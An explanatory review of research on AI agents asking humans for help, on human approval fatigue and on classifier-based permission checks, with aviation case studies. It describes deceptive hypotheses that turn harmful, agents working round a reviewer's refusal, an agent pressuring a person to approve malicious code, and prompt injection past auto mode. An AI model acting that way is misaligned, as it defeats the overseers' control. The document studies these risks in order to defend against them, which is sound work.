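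However, the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10^345,000. The limit on questions is also extremely loose: for the travel agency, it is about 2 × 10^50 if all the hypotheses start with equal weight, but the learner asked only 487 times. So the theorems prove that a learner can be safe and increasingly independent in a world without restarts, but they don't provide numbers an engineer could use.

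They also rest on three assumptions. The correct hypothesis must be among those the learner starts with. The designer must choose α well below w without knowing w. The bound on harm also requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions. A reviewer who becomes careless after fifty requests violates this last assumption, because their decisions then depend on how often the learner has asked.

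### Hypotheses that predict well until they can do harm

A hypothesis can be any computer program, including one that pursues a goal of its own. Such a program could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, gaining weight with every correct prediction, and then predict a harmful action when the error would serve its goal. Alignment researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer and the risk of ending up with one the inner alignment problem. A learner that simply followed its highest-weighted hypothesis would carry out the harmful action.

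*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post by Cohen on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that asking for help when hypotheses disagree prevents this. In the disk example, suppose 99 hypotheses predict that the engineer would certainly delete "orders-copy", and only the correct one predicts that the engineer would certainly leave it alone. The lowest probability any hypothesis gives is zero for both actions, so the learner asks. The engineer refuses to delete it, and the weights of all 99 wrong hypotheses drop to zero. A majority vote among the 100 hypotheses would have deleted the database.

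The learner can therefore ask rarely and still ask at the right time. It has no reason to ask while the harmful hypotheses predict what the demonstrator would do, because those predictions do no harm. When one of them makes a different prediction from the correct hypothesis, the disagreement triggers a question.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman tested the claim with a thought experiment. The demonstrator holds a hammer and will smash the machine if it misbehaves. Of 10 billion equally weighted hypotheses, all but one have their own goals, behave well because of the hammer, and predict an attack at the first moment when the demonstrator is distracted. With α = 10⁻⁴, the learner keeps only 10,000 hypotheses, almost certainly without the correct one, and the attack goes ahead. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the learner keeps them all and asks for help.

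Cohen replied that a small enough α can make the correct hypothesis as likely to stay as one wishes. Holtman accepted this for his example. But the limit on the number of questions grows with the inverse cube of α, so lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ raises the limit by a factor of 10²¹.

### The objections on the forum

The argument fails if the correct hypothesis isn't on the list. If every hypothesis wrongly predicts that the engineer would delete the database, the lowest probability is 1 and the learner deletes it without asking. In principle the list can include every program that runs within a given time limit, but Cohen and colleagues concede that any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but leave the proof to others.

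Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, worried that if engineers used a set of trained neural networks as the hypotheses, the networks could share the same errors, and perhaps none would resemble the demonstrator. Cohen agreed that this could happen and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked what happens if harmful hypotheses far outweigh the correct one. He imagined N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions on which the harmful ones take turns dissenting. The learner would have to ask for help every time, so the number of questions would grow in proportion to 1/w. For a hypothesis as complex as a person, he thought w could be smaller than 1/2^(100 trillion).

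Cohen considered this case unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses would soon fail to predict something ordinary, and each such failure could remove a large share of them. The number of questions would then depend on the weight of the harmful hypotheses relative to the correct one. He expected this ratio to be favourable, because a harmful program must compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to depart from it. That should make it longer than an honest program, and the learner can give longer programs less starting weight.

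Christiano doubted that honest programs would be shorter. He wrote that if the programs are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the correct one needed 100 bits more than a harmful one. If each extra bit halves a program's starting weight, the correct program would start with 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the harmful program's weight.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had published similar methods for learning from an advisor, sketched a rule that makes the dependence explicit. The rule assumes that the harmful hypotheses together have a starting weight of at most ε and that the correct one has at least δ. For a yes-or-no choice, the learner acts only if the hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if they all agree. It then asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, which is on the order of 100 when ε = 10% and δ = 0.1%. Christiano accepted the sketch for people who always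 answer the same way, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Neither had data on this ratio, so the exchange did not settle whether the method could be practical.

Another concern was how much computation the learner needs. Christiano pointed out that efficient learning methods probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, while this learner has to run many for every decision. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", likewise expected developers to prefer training methods that find one good model over methods that track a large population of models. Cohen answered that an efficient reasoner could generate only the relevant hypotheses, and that it would reach nearly the same weights and should be about as safe. Safety would then depend on the program that generates the hypotheses including the correct one.

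Christiano also asked whether many systems might stop at the same time. If thousands of agents use the same hypotheses and meet the same unfamiliar event, such as a failure at a large cloud provider, they could all halt and wait for people just when a quick response is needed. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it counts one learner's questions over its lifetime and assumes that the demonstrator always answers. Kosoy replied that people should begin with a single AI project to research how to organise the world safely, instead of overseeing huge numbers of robots this way. That would avoid the problem at first, but it wouldn't help a company that already runs thousands of agents.

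### Pursuing a goal while assuming the worst

An imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would have a strong incentive to abandon it for something more capable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design that allows an agent to outperform its mentor, the person it can ask for help. The agent has hypotheses about how the world works and which rewards follow from each action. It keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across those hypotheses is best.

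Suppose an agent has kept three hypotheses. Two assign a value of 0.9 to deleting a database, but the third, in which the shop still uses the database, assigns 0. All three assign at least 0.5 to compressing old log files. The agent compresses the logs because that plan has the better worst case. It defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst case of 0, or if the mentor might do much better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event, if a simple enough program can detect that event. The proof uses an altered copy of the correct hypothesis in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy predicts as well as the original, so the evidence can't rule it out. If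 the agent keeps the copy among its hypotheses, its worst-case reward for causing the event is zero. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/v, where v is the copy's starting weight. For v = 0.001, a probability of 99% requires β = 0.99999.

The guarantee applies to harmless and useful unprecedented events as well as harmful ones, so a very pessimistic agent would leave most innovation to its mentor. It also stops covering an event once that event has happened. After the mentor deletes a database, for example, the guarantee no longer covers deletions in general, but it still covers narrower events that have not happened, such as deleting a database that customers are using.

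Extreme pessimism also does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time.

### Asking when a case looks unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent judges whether a new case resembles earlier ones, so it does not need to assign weights to all possible worlds. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T decisions. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

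They first prove that an agent can't, in general, stay safe by asking for help only rarely. If the possible cases fall into very many groups, and the right action in one group reveals nothing about the others, an agent that seldom asks will have to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess may add only a little risk, but over enough time the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

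Their positive result therefore assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also assumes that similar cases call for similar actions, which they call local generalization. Copying the mentor's action from an old case to a new one may add risk of at most L times the distance between the two cases, where L is a constant. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying the old action adds at most one percentage point of risk.

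The agent uses a standard learning method to propose an action. Software then looks for the nearest stored case in which the mentor took that action. If the distance to that case exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts, though it occasionally asks at random to keep the learning method up to date. The rate of asking and the total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero as T grows.

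The agent is only about as safe as its mentor, though the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists for an application, it may be better to avoid it.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to collecting rewards in a world where some actions permanently close off others. They prove that the average gap between the mentor's reward and the agent's approaches zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks for help. The mentor and the agent start in the same situation and each faces the consequences of its own actions, so an irreversible mistake still counts against the agent even if it acts well afterwards.

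The share of decisions that prompt a question can fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a case, the limit on questions over T decisions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit for a million decisions would be about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 534,000 for n = 10 and 934,000 for n = 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they expect starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably.

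The theorem also assumes that the agent has a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is. In the disk example, a measure based on names and sizes would place "orders-copy" next to a hundred real spare copies, and the agent would delete it without asking. A measure that included live connections would place it far from them.

### How a panel of language models differs

Engineers can make a system ask for help whenever any model rejects an action, but this rule alone doesn't provide the guarantees. In Cohen's learner, one hypothesis is assumed to be correct, so it always rejects an action that the demonstrator would never take. A panel of language models may have no member that is always right, and Kohli's nine judges sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. In the forum discussion, Hubinger expected this problem because models from the same basic training process tend to behave alike.

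The learner also changes after every question, while a fixed panel usually doesn't. If a reviewer rejects a deletion that two models approved, those models normally keep the same influence on the next case. Engineers could record the reviewer's decisions and give less weight to models that predict them badly. But they would have to ask each model what this reviewer would do instead of whether the action is acceptable, and the system would then learn the reviewer's mistakes as well as their good judgment.

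## What reviewers do with the decisions they are handed

Plaut's agent is only about as safe as its mentor, and the cost rule needs an estimate of how often the reviewer is right. Both depend on the third premise, that the reviewer decides better than the machine would have.

The reviewer in the disk example noticed that the request was unusual, opened the connection log, understood what thousands of connections meant, and could refuse the deletion even though a colleague was waiting for disk space. This took attention, information, competence and authority, and the deletion might have gone ahead if any one of them had been missing.

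*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work, and that most earlier experiments used artificial checking tasks. A large experiment by Anthropic produced a notable result, though it also used an artificial setting.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In Claude Code's auto mode, a checking model replaces the permission prompts. Anthropic compared this mode with human review before making it the default on several plans in August 2026.

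A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

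Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

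Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the misses, because testers early in a session still approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

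With so many testers, chance can't explain the gap between people and the classifier. It's less clear how well the result carries over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer responsible for a live database might check more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful too.

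Anthropic was also testing its own product on the kind of command it is designed to block, and published the result when it announced the new default. It gives no false alarm rate for the study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for confirmation, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

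Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but don't prove the same point. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users' settings are more revealing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

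Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

Users in this comparison chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The sample also included only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic does not give the flagging rate for each mode. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order.

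### Why attention fades

If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one appears about every 20 working days. A developer who approves everything without reading is right 99.95% of the time, and the habit has no bad consequences until a dangerous prompt arrives.

Psychologists knew of this problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined the people who monitor automated factories and aircraft. She cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Watching for rare faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but then who notices when the alarm fails? Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing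 what they are", and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same habit among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

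The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They consider habit the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less.

The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review when a deadline was close. A company could therefore be wrong to read a long run of approvals as growing trust in its agent.

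Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue and habit, which take time to develop, it can affect the first decision of the day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. This may be one reason why testers who had seen few prompts still approved most of the dangerous commands. One countermeasure is to record the person's view first. In the disk example, the software could ask the engineer which databases are safe to delete before showing the agent's choice.

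Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer counts approvals as successes and trains an agent on them, a tired reviewer rewards whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficult part. The agent could then learn to produce requests that people approve without looking closely. They predict this but present no experiment showing it.

### What the prompt leaves out

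An attentive reviewer can still lack the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line.

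*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the checking model a command's effects instead. Its system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then gives the checking model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model blocks the command. In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command also deleted three tables, though its text gave no sign of this. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the checking model blocked the command.

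Another test used pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, but the program behind the command was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. Without the report, the checking model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, it blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks and 84.3% of the harmful ones. The checker was a language model, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to such a report, but a person who sees only `make migrate` can't tell the two tasks apart either. Caper can't preview everything, because it can't roll back an email or payment that has left the sealed copy.

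The reviewer of the "orders-copy" deletion would need a similar report, such as one showing how many applications were connected to the database that morning. Unlike a justification, that count is evidence from a source other than the agent.

### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers also need to understand what they see. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens this ability, because people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often and learn it properly only by acting and seeing the results. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would never have had that practice. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in operator training.

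Bainbridge also saw a difficulty that training can't remove. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". The 1,053-tester study is a modern example, at least for spotting dangerous commands.

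Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers who supervise an agent write less code themselves, lose touch with the code they must review, and then struggle to find even simple faults. An experienced developer can also be a novice at a particular task, such as reviewing code in a language they have never used. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, short studies and people's own reports, so how quickly reviewers of agents lose skill is still unknown. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift. Reviewers who must take over in an emergency need still more practice.

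### Whether the reviewer can refuse

Reviewers can reject an action at almost every approval prompt, but doing so may delay their own work or a colleague's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output and that companies drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Coding agents fail the first condition by design, because the developer who decides whether each step is safe also wants the task finished.

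A refusal may also have less effect than the reviewer expects. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are built to look for another path after a denial. If the reviewer in the disk example refuses the command that deletes the database, the agent might delete the files that store the database. The software therefore has to block the outcome, not just one command. Agents may even try to pressure the reviewer. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* reports that in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried and failed to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

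### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse that output. These requirements cover information, competence and authority fairly well, but attention is harder to legislate for, because a company can teach people about automation bias without making them less prone to it.

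These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says it moved the start date for the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* confirms that human oversight is among the postponed duties, and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that frees disk space for an online shop would probably belong to neither group.

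The Omnibus also relaxed a rule relevant to competence. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that companies no longer have to ensure sufficient knowledge about AI, only to support the development of that knowledge.

Green (2021) doubts that such rules can work. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that the evidence shows people can't provide the required oversight. Such a policy can do harm because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the damage. Green proposes instead that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

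Green wrote about governments, but a company could accept the same burden of proof. Before it counts a reviewer as a safeguard, it would measure how many bad actions that reviewer stops.

### What the automated check misses

If people do so badly, a company might leave the decision to the classifier, as many already do. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The actions that the classifier misses now matter more than those missed by a user clicking through prompts.

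*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, on 128 server and software maintenance tasks. In each task the user's aim was clear, but the request left open details such as which items the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that went beyond the authorised scope. One reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode did not send to the classifier. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did judge, and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

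In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with a newer version. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference that chance could explain. The checks in Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed more of their own agents' out-of-scope actions, 93% and 80% respectively.

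The cause was mostly missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own. Yang and colleagues then added the permitted scope to each request and had the products judge the same actions again. The table lists their results for Claude Code alongside those from the other tests. The Apollo row comes from the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions in work for Anthropic.

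| Test of auto mode | Kind of action | Missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tester study | clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Anthropic, with Apollo | synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues | scope unclear, classifier consulted | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | scope unclear, first run | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | same actions, judged again | 67% | 42% |
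| Yang and colleagues | same actions, scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The rates differ so much because the tests measure different abilities. The classifier is good at recognising commands that look dangerous but poor at inferring unstated limits. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so a real user's statement would be less complete and probably less helpful.

Harm hidden inside a program is another weak point. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that 62.7% of 102 such tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no check. They ran auto mode with a checking model from OpenAI and an agent model from another developer, so the result concerns the design of the check rather than Anthropic's models. When they replaced the built-in check with Caper and kept the same two models, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm.

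Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. In late August 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode.

Neither Ji's nor Yang's test included human reviewers, so neither shows how well people handle unclear requests, where they should have the greatest advantage. The user knows whose files they meant, and a checking model can't get that knowledge from more computing power. The third premise is therefore most plausible when the answer depends on what the person wants, and least plausible when the person has to spot one dangerous command in a long series.

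### Fewer requests and whole plans

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But the tester study suggests that even if fewer prompts kept every reviewer as fresh as the testers were at the start of a session, reviewers would still refuse only about 17% of dangerous commands. A sandbox probably prevents more harm by confining the agent than by making reviewers more attentive.

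Asking reviewers to approve whole plans looks more promising. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work begins, when it is easy to change. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, so the 39% doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans.

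Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. The plan in the disk example might read "remove unused database copies", which any engineer would approve, and the agent would make its mistake about "orders-copy" afterwards.

A plan could do more if the user also stated its limits, such as "delete only databases whose names begin with test". When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The user then sets the limits once at the start instead of giving many approvals later, and software can enforce those limits on each action.

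### A check before the person

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave an automated check to people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group of 34 people decided on every action. Another group of 44 decided only on the 10 actions that a model had escalated, which included all 7 excessive ones. The second group had fewer decisions to make but was no stricter, approving 46% of the excessive actions compared with 40% in the first group.

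The task took minutes and most of the alarms were real, so neither fatigue nor rare alarms can explain this result. The prompts described each action in plain language but did not say that it exceeded the assigned task. Some participants may also have liked the extra actions. In the filtered group, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Users are entitled to give an agent more authority than they first did, so not every approval was a mistake.

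A third group, of 35 people, wrote rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, which suggests that people put off hard decisions and later approve the actions with little scrutiny.

The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the flag. If auto mode had sent each command it flagged in Anthropic's study to a tester, and the tester had answered as before, the two together would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13%. Auto mode stopped 937 by blocking them itself. A prompt marked as suspicious would probably get more attention than a routine one, but Yan's results give little reason to expect that this would close the gap.

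It's safer to let the flag block the action and require evidence before a person can overturn the flag. In the disk example, the software could keep the deletion blocked until the reviewer has opened the connection log. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, even in auto mode.

### Planted test cases

A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors among real requests and counting how many they stop. Anthropic's study did this once with each tester. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing it routinely and giving reviewers who miss a planted error a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to rate employees.

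Measuring how often a reviewer stops planted cases is slow. If a reviewer stops 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With one planted case in every 50 requests, collecting even those 20 cases takes 1,000 requests. Pooling results across a team gives a usable figure sooner but hides differences between reviewers.

Planted cases also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against similar proposals to artificially make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company can reduce that risk by telling reviewers soon afterwards which cases it planted, so they don't blame the agent for errors it never made. The planted cases also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A reviewer who learns to spot an obvious command to erase a disk may still approve deleting a database called "orders-copy".

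## Handovers in aircraft, driverless cars and cancer screening

Pilots, remote staff for driverless cars, and radiologists take over from automatic systems as part of their jobs and are responsible for the result, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study had no stake in the code. Accident investigators, city officials, and medical researchers have recorded how handovers go in these jobs.

### Air France 447

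An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three separate systems, each with its own pitot probe, a small tube that faces the oncoming air. The flight-control computers normally combine the three readings by taking the middle value, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators. If one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. If the remaining two then drift apart, the computers reject both and switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections. They also switch to this mode if the combined speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

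This arrangement works well when one probe is faulty. But on 1 June 2009, on a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals probably blocked all three probes within seconds of one another. Like models that share a mistake, the probes failed together because they were exposed to the same conditions. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
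| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left display shows a correct speed again, after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. |
| about 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the speeds become invalid and the warning stops. |
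| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

The computers detected the problem within two seconds. The crew then had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and less than four and a half minutes in all.

At first the pilots needed to do very little. BEA simulated most of the first minute without any pilot input and found that the plane would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. Instead, the copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The plane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

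Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic systems and set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which keeps the plane flying safely without a speed reading. The crew of flight 447 knew they had lost their speed readings but never connected this with the procedure. One copilot read out some of the messages on the warning display, in no clear order. The ones he read out described consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and included no instructions for dealing with the lost speed readings.

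Other signals were misleading. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot how to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. When it came back at 2:10:26, its setting called for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The stall warning was even more misleading. To prevent false alarms, the computers treat the readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid and silence the warning if all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots. But the plane was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its wings at more than 40 degrees to the airflow, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who didn't know the rule could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

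All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one of them four months earlier. But the exercise simulated a flight shortly after take-off, with the normal protections working and no alarms. Air France had chosen that phase because errors near the ground seemed the most dangerous.

BEA also examined 13 other cases in which A330s or similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Those crews did much better, keeping their altitude within about 1,000 feet apart from some deliberate descents. Yet BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure, and four crews had not recognised the problem. They coped because the faults were short and the pilots concentrated on flying steadily. A long record of uneventful handovers can therefore hide that people don't know, or don't use, the procedure meant for a bad one.

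Air France had some warning. Between May 2008 and March 2009, its pilots reported nine such incidents and mentioned a stall warning in seven of the reports. Two captains wrote that the failure could destabilise a crew. After the crash, the airline found six more incidents in its flight data that nobody had reported in that way. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, modifications including new probes had begun two days before the accident.

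### The 737 MAX alert

The A330's computers compared sensor readings and stopped using those they classed as unreliable. On the Boeing 737 MAX, erroneous data from a single sensor could activate flight-control software. *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that this software played a role in two crashes less than five months apart. Elfrink, in *The Washington Post*, put the death toll at 346.

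The sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that lit up when the sensors disagreed, but its engineers mistakenly linked the alert to a separate angle-of-attack display, which airlines could buy as an extra. About one-fifth of customers bought the display, according to Aviation Today (2019), so the alert didn't work for the rest, including the operators of both aircraft that crashed. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that safe operation didn't depend on the alert, and told neither the airlines nor the US aviation regulator. It planned to correct the link in a later software update.

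The first crash happened in October 2018. That December, a Boeing safety board reviewed the missing alert and again concluded that it was not a safety issue, according to a company statement (ASDNews, 2019). Boeing shared this conclusion with the regulator. The second crash followed in March 2019.

Boeing's defence deserves some weight. Its *737 MAX Updates* (2019) points out that no recommended pilot action, checklist or training relied on the alert, and describes the alert as additional context that helps pilots understand why their two displays show different speeds or altitudes. So even a working alert would have given the crews a clue rather than an instruction, and nobody can be sure that it would have saved them.

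Besides lighting up a message, a disagreement between the sensors could have kept the flight-control software inactive, if the software had compared them before acting. With only two sensors, the software couldn't have determined which was wrong, so it would have had to leave the flying to the pilots. The A330 has three, so it can outvote a single faulty reading and carry on.

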